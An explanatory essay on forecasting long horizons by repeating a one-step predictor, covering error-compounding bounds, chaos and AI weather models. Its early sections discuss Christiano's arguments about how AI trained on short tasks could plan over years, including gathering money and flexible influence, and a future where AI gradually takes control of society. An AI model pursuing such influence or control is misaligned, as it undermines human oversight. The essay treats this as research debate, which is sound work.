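# Repeating a short-term predictor to forecast long horizons, and what that allows a planner to do

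## The proposal: predict one step, then repeat

A model that predicts what happens next can also forecast the distant future if it takes each prediction as its next input and repeats this until it reaches the target date. Weather models simulate the atmosphere this way, a few minutes at a time, and language models write long texts one word fragment at a time. The method is attractive because short-term data are usually plentiful and long-term data scarce. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), named repeated short-term prediction as one way an AI system that has learned only from short tasks could come to plan over years.

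### A year of water levels

Suppose a reservoir's operators use ten years of daily records to train a model that predicts tomorrow's water level from today's. The records contain about 3,650 examples of one day following another but only ten non-overlapping year-long stretches, so a model trained to predict a year ahead in one step would have very little to learn from. The operators can instead forecast a year ahead by running the daily model repeatedly. On 1 January they enter the measured level, say 40.0 metres, and the model predicts 40.1 for 2 January. They then enter 40.1 as though they had measured it, get a prediction for 3 January, and continue in the same way. After 365 rounds they have a forecast for the next 1 January, having used a measured level only for the first input.

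The daily model is a *one-step predictor*, a learned model that takes the present state and predicts the state one step later. If the operators can open a gate to release water, the predictor also takes the gate setting (the *action*) as input. A *rollout* is the forecast made by repeatedly feeding the predictor's output back in as the present state. If f is the predictor, x₀ is the true level today, aₜ is the gate setting on day t, and a hat marks a predicted value, then the rollout is x̂₁ = f(x₀, a₀), x̂₂ = f(x̂₁, a₁), and so on to x̂₃₆₅ = f(x̂₃₆₄, a₃₆₄). The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a prediction reaches, which is a day for a single use of f and a year for the whole chain, which uses the same f at every step.

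A level of 40 metres in April, with snow on the hills, leads to a quite different month from a level of 40 metres in August, with none, but a predictor whose only input is the level must treat them alike. This may barely affect tomorrow's forecast but could cause a large error in a forecast of the summer. The state should therefore include whatever affects what comes next, such as season, snow and recent rain, and the predictor must predict all of these too, because the next round needs them as inputs. Some of what matters will still be unobserved, so *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from an environment with a hidden state that an agent only partially observes. The agent keeps a belief about the hidden state and updates it as observations arrive, but none arrive during a rollout.

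A forecast can be a *point forecast*, which gives one value, such as 41.3 metres on 1 June, or a *probability forecast*, which spreads probability over the possible values. A rollout can produce either. If the operators feed back the model's single best guess each day, they get one line through the year. If the model gives a distribution for tomorrow's level, they can draw a level from it at random, feed that back, and repeat until December. A thousand such runs give a thousand possible years, and if the water tops the spillway in fifty of them, the forecast chance of an overflow is 5 per cent. The best-guess line might stay well below the spillway all year, so someone who looked only at that line would see no reason to prepare for a flood.

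### Acting on a forecast

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "open the gate whenever the level passes 42 metres". A *planner* is a procedure that compares possible actions by their predicted outcomes. The operators' planner could simulate the year with the gate opening at 42 metres, then at 44, and choose the rule with the better predicted result. It could also search over sequences of daily decisions, but it could not check them all, because a gate that is either open or shut each day allows 2³⁶⁵ different years, or about 10¹¹⁰. *Replanning* means taking only the first action of a plan, observing the result, and planning again, so that each morning a gauge reading replaces yesterday's prediction.

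Researchers call a learned predictor whose inputs include actions a *world model* when they use it for planning or for training a policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try actions out there first, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Some researchers judge a world model by how well it reveals the structure of the present situation, and others by how well it simulates what happens next, but Christiano's argument needs only the second ability. The Shanghai team wants understanding to come first, with rollouts used to test and refine it, and counts compounding prediction errors among the field's open problems.

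### Christiano's claim

Christiano made the proposal in the comments under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, an essay by Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety. The exchange dates from about 2021, since Christiano says in it that his views had shifted in the two years since his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). *What Failure Looks Like* described a future in which AI systems, selected by trial and error for their results on easily measured goals, gradually take control of society's direction. Ngo objected that trial and error is very hard to use on real-world tasks that take a long time to produce results. He thought developers would more likely train reasoning skills on tasks with quick feedback and transfer them to the slow ones, and he saw little reason why systems that understood the world in detail would then favour easily measured goals.

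Christiano called this the key point and admitted that his essay had glossed over it. He replied with a list of ways in which a model could go from, say, a horizon of 100 days to one of 10,000. One was to have a short-term predictor and apply it over more and more steps. If the predictor generalises (keeps working on cases unlike those it learned from), he added in a parenthesis, "there are tons of approaches to acting that would generalize". His other routes were these:

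- A system could acquire money and other flexible influence today, and tomorrow switch to a policy with a horizon one day shorter, whether that leaves 99 days or 9,999.
- It could reason deductively about which actions are good, since deduction seems to carry over well from a messy body of facts to new and very different ones.
- Having learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and so on up to weeks, it could use the same procedure to group weeks into months and months into years.

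He also considered the many ways of reasoning that nobody can describe in a sentence, some of which will extend to longer horizons and some of which won't. He argued that if developers train a model over 3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes, and so on, training will gradually remove the ones that don't extend.

This is plausible within the range of time that training covers. But training can only remove a habit that fails somewhere in that range, and a habit that works up to 100 days but fails at 200 will pass every test that stops at 100. Later in the thread, Christiano imagined developers who train systems on human evaluations made after a week, then choose which ones to deploy using evaluations made after a year. Even then, he thought there was a significant probability that the systems would work over the year but not indefinitely.

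Christiano was more hopeful about modest extensions. If gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its error) can handle everything from one second to one month, it has already covered six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years adds only about one more. Going from 100 to 10,000 days would add two. Counting in orders of magnitude suits the approach that moves through larger and larger units of time, which he compared to working on a log scale. It suits the repeated predictor less well, because a model that predicts one day at a time needs 100 rounds to reach day 100 and 10,000 to reach day 10,000, and each extra round can add error.

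Christiano was not recommending this approach. He wrote that he often insists on *not* relying on generalisation when designing algorithms, because he does not expect it to reliably work the way people hope. He still thought it important for getting a sense of what AI systems will do, since a route to long-range planning can be likely enough to worry about even if it is too unreliable to build on.

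### Good at 100 minutes, so why not at 1,000?

To find out where Ngo stood, Christiano asked him to suppose that a system had been trained to make good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Was there really not much reason to think it would make a good prediction over 1,000 minutes? He also asked whether a system that had learned to get high rewards across many simulated environments would try to get high rewards in the real world. He called both "pretty wide open empirical questions" and added that the hopeful view is fairly common in machine learning.

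Ngo answered that doing a task over a much longer time usually means doing a very different task. For example, reducing reported crime over 10 or 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year or ten years. But he conceded that "making predictions" is perhaps an exception, because it is a very natural concept that transfers straightforwardly from simulations to reality. This would probably depend a lot on the type of prediction.

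That is a sizeable concession, but it covers only part of the claim. Predicting the reservoir's level a year from now by rollout is one task repeated 365 times, whereas preventing floods requires different actions over different horizons. This afternoon it means opening a gate, while over twenty years it may mean dredging the lake or building a second dam, and the daily predictor has no input for a second dam. Christiano agreed that maximising wealth over 100 minutes is very different from maximising it over a year, and observed that the short version is also almost useless. He argued that developers will therefore move to horizons where preparation and flexible influence are useful, and that those horizons will be long enough to resemble still longer ones.

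The test question is also ambiguous. A system could answer it by predicting 1,000 minutes ahead in a single step, which is a longer horizon than it saw in training. Or it could make ten predictions of 100 minutes each, or a thousand of one minute, so that no single prediction reaches further than those in training. From the second prediction on, though, its input would be a state it had predicted rather than one that was observed, and that kind of input would be new to it.

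In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that makes a different proposal, Arun imagines a model called Requiem whose forecasts are excellent at one and two weeks and remain better than the best human forecasters' at one month. In August, its users ask about a presidential election in November. The answer looks more polished than Requiem's short-range forecasts, but events do not follow its reasoning, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have got right. Requiem was largely capable of a good forecast, but training had rewarded accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month, and had rewarded longer forecasts for looking good to a grader who judged them immediately. The case is invented, but the mechanism is credible enough to show that a good record at 1, 10 and 100 minutes does not by itself show how a system will forecast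 at 1,000. A rollout would avoid the three-month question, which Requiem was not trained on, by asking for a one-month forecast three times, but the second forecast would start from Requiem's own prediction for September.

### The premises

Christiano's parenthesis packs several claims into one conditional. Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. The one-step predictor is good: starting from a true state, its prediction comes close to what happens one step later.
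2. It stays good when repeated: the rollout is still close to what happens after many steps.
3. A good long forecast is enough to act well.

The operators can check one-step accuracy any morning by comparing yesterday's prediction with the gauge, but this doesn't show that the predictor stays accurate when repeated. A predictor that puts every day's level one centimetre too high will look excellent each morning, yet if the errors add up, its forecast for the end of the year will be 3.65 metres too high. The proposal therefore depends largely on the condition "if your predictor generalizes".

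A planner can choose badly even when the forecasts have a good record. The reservoir's data come from years when people ran the gate in the usual ways, but the planner may want to know what happens if the gate stays shut all spring, which nobody has tried. In another respect, choosing an action requires less accuracy than forecasting. To choose between opening the gate at 42 metres and opening it at 44, the planner only has to identify which would lead to the better year, so an error that shifts both forecasts by the same amount may not change the choice.

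Christiano gave a reason to think that developers could rely heavily on prediction. They judge a system partly by evidence that is slow and expensive to collect, such as how it performs over a year of use. If they can train a predictor of that evidence, they can use its predictions for training and planning. He thought such prediction problems were often much easier than the sophisticated behaviour they would help to produce, though this was an informal judgement and he pointed to no experiment. He also thought that direct evidence might be less scarce than Ngo supposed, and considered 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans quite realistic. For example, a thousand reservoirs with ten years of records each would supply 10,000 reservoir-years. Where such data exist, a developer has less need to repeat a short-term predictor to forecast long horizons.

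The three premises together don't determine what goal the system would pursue. A rollout predicts water levels but does not rank them. The power company wants the lake full, and the town downstream wants it low before the snow melts. Both could use the same accurate forecast to choose opposite gate settings. Christiano expected many of these long-range planners to pursue goals closely related to those they had pursued over short horizons. He thought it "completely unclear" that a system able to plan further ahead would also extend its goals from what people can measure to what they cannot.

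## How a one-step error grows when predictions are fed back

Each day's forecast in a rollout contains new error from the predictor as well as error inherited from the previous day's forecast, which was already slightly wrong. The usefulness of a year-long forecast depends mostly on whether the predictor shrinks, preserves or magnifies the inherited error.

### The recursion

Let xₖ be the true water level after k days and x̂ₖ the level in the rollout, with the same gate settings in both. The *rollout error* eₖ is the distance between them. As before, f is the one-step predictor, and g will stand for the real process, so x̂ₖ₊₁ = f(x̂ₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ). (The gate setting is the same on both sides, so it can stay out of the notation.)

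The derivation assumes that the *one-step error*, the predictor's error for the next day's level when it starts from a true level, is at most ε. It also assumes that one-step predictions from two different levels are at most L times as far apart as the levels themselves. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, but "stretching factor" describes it better.

Tomorrow's rollout error is the distance between f(x̂ₖ) and g(xₖ). To split it up, consider f(xₖ), the prediction that f would make from the true level. Going from f(x̂ₖ) to g(xₖ) by way of f(xₖ) can't be shorter than going directly, so

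eₖ₊₁ = |f(x̂ₖ) − g(xₖ)| ≤ |f(x̂ₖ) − f(xₖ)| + |f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)|.

The term |f(x̂ₖ) − f(xₖ)| compares two runs of the same predictor from levels that are eₖ apart, so it is at most L·eₖ. The term |f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)| is a one-step error from a true level, so it is at most ε. Therefore

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε.

The rollout begins at a measured level, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality again and again gives e₁ ≤ ε, then e₂ ≤ Lε + ε, then e₃ ≤ L²ε + Lε + ε, and after k steps

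eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If L = 1, the bracket is just k and the bound is kε. Otherwise, call the bracket S. Multiplying S by L and subtracting S cancels everything except Lᵏ − 1, so S = (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) and

eₖ ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of bound to a 2018 paper by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) takes L from the real process instead of the learned predictor, so its derivation uses g(x̂ₖ) as the intermediate term instead of f(xₖ). That version requires the predictor to be accurate at the levels the rollout visits, including any that the real lake would never have reached. In the version above, the predictor only has to be accurate at true levels, where the operators check it each morning. They can also probe the predictor's L by running it from as many pairs of levels as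 they like.

### What the stretching factor does to a centimetre

Take ε = 0.01, which is one centimetre if the level is in metres. The bound on the rollout error is then:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, each error shrinks by a tenth every day, and the total levels off at ε/(1 − L), or 10 centimetres. With L = 1, each error stays the same size and the total grows linearly. With L = 1.1, the bound passes 11 metres by day 50 and a kilometre by day 100. No reservoir forecast will be wrong by a kilometre, so by then the bound places no useful limit on the error.

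The stretching factor L also determines how much a more accurate predictor extends the forecast horizon. Suppose the operators can tolerate an error of one metre and cut the one-step error from a centimetre to a millimetre. If L = 1, the horizon over which the bound stays within a metre goes from 100 days to 1,000. If L = 1.1, it goes from about 25 days to about 48. If L = 0.9, the bound stays within a metre at every horizon, even before the improvement.

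The factor is below 1 for processes that settle. When a lake spills over a fixed weir, a higher lake spills more, so two different starting levels converge. The factor is 1 for processes that only accumulate. If the lake's outlets are shut, it keeps whatever flows in, so a one-centimetre error in March is still one centimetre in June. The factor is above 1 when a small difference produces a larger one, as with a pole balanced on a fingertip, an epidemic in its early weeks, or the weather, which is chaotic. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes factors above 1 as the norm for chaotic systems and for robot tasks with a lot of physical contact. That seems right at least for contact, since a robot finger that arrives a millimetre off can miss the edge it was meant to catch.

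The same lake can belong to more than one of these kinds. Errors shrink while water runs over the weir and stay the same size when the level drops below it. But L is the maximum over all the states considered, so one region with a high factor determines the value used for the whole rollout.

### An upper bound, and often a very loose one

The recursion assumes the worst stretching at every step, and it also assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. For a linear predictor, *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation, in which the rollout error is the sum of the one-step errors, each carried forward through the remaining steps. These errors are vectors, so they can cancel as well as reinforce one another, and a longer rollout does not necessarily have a larger error than a shorter one.

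With L = 1, the predictor that is always a centimetre too high reaches the bound of 100 centimetres after 100 days. If a coin toss instead decides whether each day's error is a centimetre up or down, the typical total after 100 days is √100 centimetres, or 10. A small constant bias can therefore produce a larger total error over a long rollout than bigger daily errors that go both ways. The operators would detect such a bias if they averaged the errors from the morning checks instead of just noting that each one was small.

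Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found a much bigger gap between the bound and the measured error. They trained predictors on seven kinds of simulated network, each with 50 nodes, and estimated a stretching factor for each kind, ranging from 8.7 to 225. Even a factor of 8.7, applied 32 times, would multiply an error by about 10³⁰. Yet the typical measured error hardly changed between 4 steps and 32. Some runs did blow up, including all three on a network with a few heavily connected hubs, where the factor was 24, but none did on the fully connected network, where it was 225. So the factor predicted neither the size of the error nor which rollouts would fail. A likely reason is that they computed it by multiplying a worst case for the network by one for each layer of the predictor, whereas one of the functions inside such a predictor flattens large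 inputs and so damps large errors.

### Experiments on what drives the error

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested how a system's stability affects the growth of prediction error. They built a simple simulated system with three state variables and adjustable stability, trained neural networks to predict one step of it, and then fed their predictions back in to forecast further ahead. When the system was stable, the error soon settled at a steady value. The error got much worse as the system approached instability, and beyond that point it diverged too fast to compute or plot sensibly.

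Other factors mattered less. More noise made the predictions worse but did not make them diverge faster. Going from 3 state variables to 81 barely changed how fast errors compounded, provided the researchers kept the system from becoming less stable as it grew. The network's depth and layer size hardly mattered on this system. The choice of model sometimes mattered on simulated robots, but the best model for one robot was not the best for another. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's dynamics were the strongest factor in both the shape and the size of the error.

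An error that levels off is encouraging for anyone forecasting a system that settles, but only if it levels off at a low value. In most of the cases studied, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the simple system, a baseline that predicted zero at every step did about as well as the neural networks.

A more recent preprint, *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026), measures how much a learned predictor stretches the distance between two states. Bhand and Joshi ran the predictor for 20 steps from each state in a pair, divided the final distance between the two runs by the initial one, and reported the ratio that 95 per cent of pairs stayed below. For videos of drifting handwritten digits, this ratio averaged 4.96 when they trained on single steps, or about 1.08 per step. When they also penalised disagreement over as many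 as 20 steps, the 20-step ratio fell to 1.01 and the prediction error at step 20 halved.

So training can change the factor, but it changed much less on the tasks with actions, which are the ones that matter to a planner. On a swinging pendulum the 20-step figure fell from 2.51 to 1.74, and for a pole balanced on a moving cart it stayed near 3, although the prediction error there did fall. A factor above 1 may be correct here, because two real poles that start with slightly different tilts move apart as they fall, and a predictor that brought them together would be wrong. The study is small, with between two and six runs per setting in most of its comparisons, and its results suggest that 1 is not a special threshold. On the digit videos, a much lighter penalty had already halved the error, though the factor did not fall below 1 in any run.

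### Measuring error between distributions

So far, we have measured error as the distance between the predicted level and the true one. If the predictor gives probabilities, we can instead measure error by *total variation*, which removes the stretching factor. The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If one forecast puts the chance of an overflow at 5 per cent and another puts it at 8, and they differ by no more than that on any other event, the total variation between them is 0.03. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

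Suppose that, from every true state, the predictor's distribution for the next day is within ε of the real one in total variation. Then we can draw a real next day and a predicted one jointly so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. If we draw a real and a simulated sequence of H days this way, starting from the same state, the chance that they first differ on any given day is at most ε, so the chance that they differ at all is at most Hε. The probability of any event over those H days therefore differs between the real and simulated sequences by at most Hε. For a year of daily steps with ε = 0.0001, this bound is 3.65 percentage points, so if the simulated chance of an overflow is 5 per cent, the true chance is between about 1.4 and 8.7 per cent.

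Errors aren't amplified here because total variation treats two years as completely different as soon as they diverge, and they can't become more different after that. But it doesn't measure how far apart they are. If a predictor is certain the level will be 40.01 metres when it will certainly be 40.00, its total variation from the truth is 1, the same as if it had predicted 90. For that predictor, Hε is useless from the first day, while the distance recursion with L = 0.9 would bound its error at 10 centimetres over any horizon.

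### Why practice looks worse than theory

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) tries to resolve a puzzle centred on these two ways of measuring error. Model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a predictor of its environment and uses it to find actions that earn reward, is notorious for compounding errors. Yet in the standard theory, which rests on a result called the simulation lemma, the error grows only linearly with the horizon, and in general no method that learns from single steps can do better.

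Jiang's proposed explanation is that theorists and practitioners train different kinds of predictor. The theory assumes a probabilistic predictor fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. If the model class contains the true process (is well-specified) and there is enough data, this makes the total variation small wherever the data lie. If the data also cover the states that the policy will visit, linear growth follows. In practice, most deep-learning systems predict a single next state, and training minimises its squared distance from the state that followed. Minimising this distance does not make the total variation small without further assumptions.

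It can also produce states that cannot occur. Suppose the reservoir has two gates linked so that exactly one is open at any time, and operators choose between them effectively at random. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error has both gates half open. The rollout feeds this impossible state back into the predictor, which must then make its next prediction from a state that appears nowhere in its records. Jiang points to 2017 experiments by Erik Talvitie in which models of raw pixels easily generated images that the real system could never produce, often making the rollouts inaccurate. On this account, the problem may be how the one-step error is measured rather than the repetition itself.

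Jiang notes that squared distance is still an adequate measure when states close to each other are also close in value, as they are in the linear systems that control engineers like to work with. States whose water levels differ by a centimetre usually have similar values, but states that differ in the arrangement of the two gates may not. A predictor of news or conversation would face something like the gate problem at almost every step.

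### When longer need not mean worse

In theory, error can grow even more slowly than linearly with the horizon. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied a problem closely related to the rollout, in which a system learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations and then acts on its own predictions. An early mistake can also lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes in this setting, and earlier analyses had suggested that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the horizon.

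They found that it need not. The training has to use log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened (minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood). The class has to be well-specified. Then, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

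where R is the largest total reward available, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5 per cent of R. The horizon H does not appear at all.

This is consistent with an error of Hε because, roughly, ε itself shrinks as H grows. A demonstration that is ten times as long contains ten times as many examples of the expert's rule, and if the same rule applies at every step, the learner learns it that much better.

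The experiments mostly support this. Foster and colleagues trained imitators at horizons from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, where a player shoots down enemies. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. As the horizon grew, the shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. However, when a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences made the results worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since the network needs more capacity to keep track of more brackets, and they found some support for this in the size of the expert network's weights. In Walker2d, squared error did about as well as log loss. They suggest that this is because the two are nearly the same for the bell-curve policies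 used there, so this result is weak evidence against Jiang.

This result has a serious limitation for forecasting beyond the training horizon. To get a guarantee at 500 steps, the learner needs demonstrations 500 steps long, and the experimenters collected new data for each horizon. Christiano's system has 100 days of data and has to forecast 10,000 days. The theorem rules out one reason to expect long rollouts to fail, but it guarantees nothing about a period with no records.

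### When the model class is wrong

The imitators in Walker2d and BeamRider had the same network design as the experts they copied, so the experimenters knew that the right answer was in the class. Forecasters of the real world rarely have that guarantee. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the right answer. The paper deals mainly with models that generate text, where each step of the rollout is one word fragment, or *token*.

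In one example, a class of models includes one whose distribution over whole sequences is close to the truth, with a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε². (Hellinger distance is related to total variation.) Next-token training with log loss nevertheless picks a different model from the class, whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the sequence length, until it reaches its maximum. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.001, then, ignoring constants, the one that training picks could have a squared distance of 0.5 over 500 tokens. More data won't fix this, because the wrong model has the lower expected log loss.

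A better one-step objective will not prevent error from growing with the horizon H, at least in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that works by adding up losses over individual steps can end up worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to H. The proof relies on extreme cases in which the best model's error is vanishingly small, and the researchers say they would like a stronger construction. A method that scores entire sequences against each other can avoid the growth, but it is impractical to run. The researchers also showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor from growing with the horizon, even for a simple class of linear models.

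The reservoir predictor that takes only the level as input is misspecified in this sense, because it can't account for snow however many years of records the operators have. Feeding predictions back multiplies whatever error remains in the best available model by a factor that grows with the horizon. Once the records are reasonably long, adding snow as an input could therefore improve the year-ahead forecast more than adding another decade of levels.

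## What no predictor can foresee, and what it can still get right

A predictor that matched the real process exactly would have no one-step error, yet its rollout could still end up far from what happens. The error bounds above assumed the first measurement was exact, but every gauge has some error. If small differences grow over time in the real process, a perfect predictor will make the gauge's error grow in the same way, so improving the predictor can't remove this limit.

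### Chaos and the cost of another day

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that describe, in very simplified form, how heated air circulates. They contain no randomness, so the present state fixes everything that follows. Yet two runs that start almost identically separate exponentially, until they resemble each other no more than two moments picked at random. Mathematicians call such a system *chaotic*, and they call the average rate of separation its leading *Lyapunov exponent*, λ. A small initial error δ grows to about δ·exp(λt) after time t. If the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast is useful until δ·exp(λT) = Δ, which gives a horizon of

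T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the instruments' precision. If errors double every two days, λ = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so instruments a thousand times more precise extend the horizon by 6.9/0.35, or about 20 days. Gaining another 20 days would require instruments a million times more precise than the originals.

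Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how much a forecast can depend on the initial weather. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they found small changes to the initial weather that made a simulated Fiona behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012. Changes to the weather around the hurricane mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself. Because they searched for the most effective changes, an ordinary measurement error of the same size would usually have less effect.

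The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, which is true of Lorenz's three equations but too optimistic for the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that smaller errors grow faster in a system with many scales of motion, so shrinking the initial error brings diminishing returns. They call this the "real" butterfly effect. For example, suppose that an error in the largest weather patterns takes five days to ruin a forecast. An error confined to features half that size takes two and a half days to spread to the largest patterns, an error in features a quarter of the size takes a day and a quarter to spread to the half-size ones, and so on. Measuring ever smaller features then gives a horizon of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never reaches 10.

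Those numbers are invented, but the atmosphere does seem to have a limit of roughly this length. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an announcement from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), most of the information in the atmosphere's initial state is gone after about two weeks.

### Randomness and unmeasured causes

Some processes are random, and others look random because their causes are missing from the data. If a farmer upstream sometimes opens a sluice, the data will show unexplained rises in the reservoir's level, whether the farmer follows a schedule or decides by tossing a coin each morning. If there is a schedule, the operators could ask for it and add it to the predictor's inputs to improve the forecast, but no extra input would help with a coin toss.

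Randomness limits a forecast even when nothing amplifies errors. Suppose the lake spills over a weir, so that each day it keeps nine-tenths of its distance from its usual level, and the weather then raises or lowers it by a centimetre at random. Suppose also that the operators know this rule exactly. If the lake starts 10 centimetres high, less than half a centimetre of that remains after 30 days. By then the random changes have produced a typical spread of 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or 2.3 centimetres, which is where the spread levels off. From then on, the best possible forecast for any particular day is little more than the lake's usual range.

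### The path and its statistics

This usual range is the lake's equivalent of a climate. A forecast of the *path* gives the state on each day, and a forecast of the *statistics* gives averages, spreads and the frequency of extremes. Three years from now, July in London will probably be warmer than January, though nobody can predict whether it will rain on 14 July. Similarly, two runs of Lorenz's equations soon diverge, but nearly every run spends the same share of its time in each region, so their long-run averages agree. A model's forecast of the path can therefore be wrong within weeks even if it correctly predicts how often the lake floods in a century.

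A low one-step error does not guarantee realistic extremes over a long forecast. For the lake above the weir, the rule with the smallest possible expected squared error predicts that tomorrow's distance from the usual level will be nine-tenths of today's. When this rule is applied repeatedly to its own output, the forecast settles at the usual level and stays there for a hundred years, so it gets the average right but contains no floods or droughts. Adding a random centimetre-sized change each day would restore the extremes, but it would increase the one-step squared error.

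A small error in the learned equations can ruin the long-run statistics even in Lorenz's system, which has no randomness to average away. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) found this in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, after training neural networks on 10,000 points from the system. A simple network had an average relative error below 5 per cent on 8,000 test points, but when they ran it forward, it followed a path unlike almost any that the true equations produce. Turning its long-run distribution into the true one would mean moving probability an average of 19 units, in a system whose variables range over a few tens of units.

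They also trained networks to match the system's *Jacobian*, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The distance fell from 19 to 0.7 for the simple network, and by roughly a factor of eight or more for two other designs. Networks trained with and without Jacobian matching had comparable ordinary prediction errors, so the usual test would not have distinguished them.

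The networks with the ordinary training learned roughly how fast nearby runs separate, but they learned the wrong strength for the pull that returns stray states to the system's usual range. That probably explains the odd paths, since every rollout strays a little and a faulty pull can let it drift into states the real system never visits.

For an idealised class of chaotic systems, a model whose outputs and Jacobian are both close enough to the true system's has a property called *shadowing*. For every true path, some run of the model starts from a slightly different state and stays near that path forever. A forecast that starts from the measured state will still diverge from the true path, but the model's runs can be realistic. The training method needs the true Jacobian, which researchers can calculate if they have the system's equations, but a reservoir's daily records do not contain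 it.

### How learned weather models run

Weather models are the best test of these ideas because their rollouts can soon be compared with the actual weather. Their state consists of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity on a grid that covers the globe at many heights. A neural network takes this state and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Most of these models train on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast requires running the network 40 times.

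GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, gave a single forecast. Like other models of its generation, it was trained to minimise squared error, so its forecasts blurred as uncertainty grew, much as the best rule for the lake flattened its floods. GenCast, its 2025 successor, builds each new state from random noise and the two preceding states. Running it again with different noise gives another possible future, and a set of these runs is called an *ensemble*. Physics-based ensembles instead vary the initial conditions and some details of the model.

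Several newer models learn to produce ensembles by minimising the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For an ensemble, this is the average distance between its members and what happened, minus half the average distance between one member and another. Lower scores are better. Suppose a storm will bring either 10 centimetres of rain or none, with equal probability. If every member predicts 5 centimetres, the forecast is always 5 away from the outcome and its members do not differ, so it scores 5. If each member predicts 0 or 10 at random, the average distance from the outcome is still 5, but the members are also 5 apart on average, so the expected score is 2.5. The model therefore learns not to blur the possible outcomes into their average. ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, confirms that members of its AI ensemble do not show the smoothing seen in its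 single AI forecast.

### How far ahead they are accurate

ECMWF began running its single AI forecast regularly in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025) and added a 51-member ensemble in July. Both run alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physics-based system for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, the improvement amounts to up to a day of extra lead time. The AI ensemble achieves this on a coarser grid, with points 31 kilometres apart instead of 9.

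Even with this advantage, forecasts are useful only so far ahead. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) compares several AI ensembles at lead times from six hours to 15 days. ECMWF's ensemble performed best throughout, but by day 15 all of them had decayed towards *climatology*, the forecast that gives only the usual range for the place and season. This is roughly what one would expect from a two-week limit.

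Some slower patterns remain predictable for longer. ECMWF's experimental model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead takes 24-hour steps instead of six-hour ones, which cuts the rollout from 168 steps to 42 and limits the build-up of errors. ECMWF finds that the model matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. It also gives skilful forecasts of the storms in a slow-moving tropical weather pattern, the Madden–Julian Oscillation, for about eight days longer. But in the fourth week, ECMWF treats the output as a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast.

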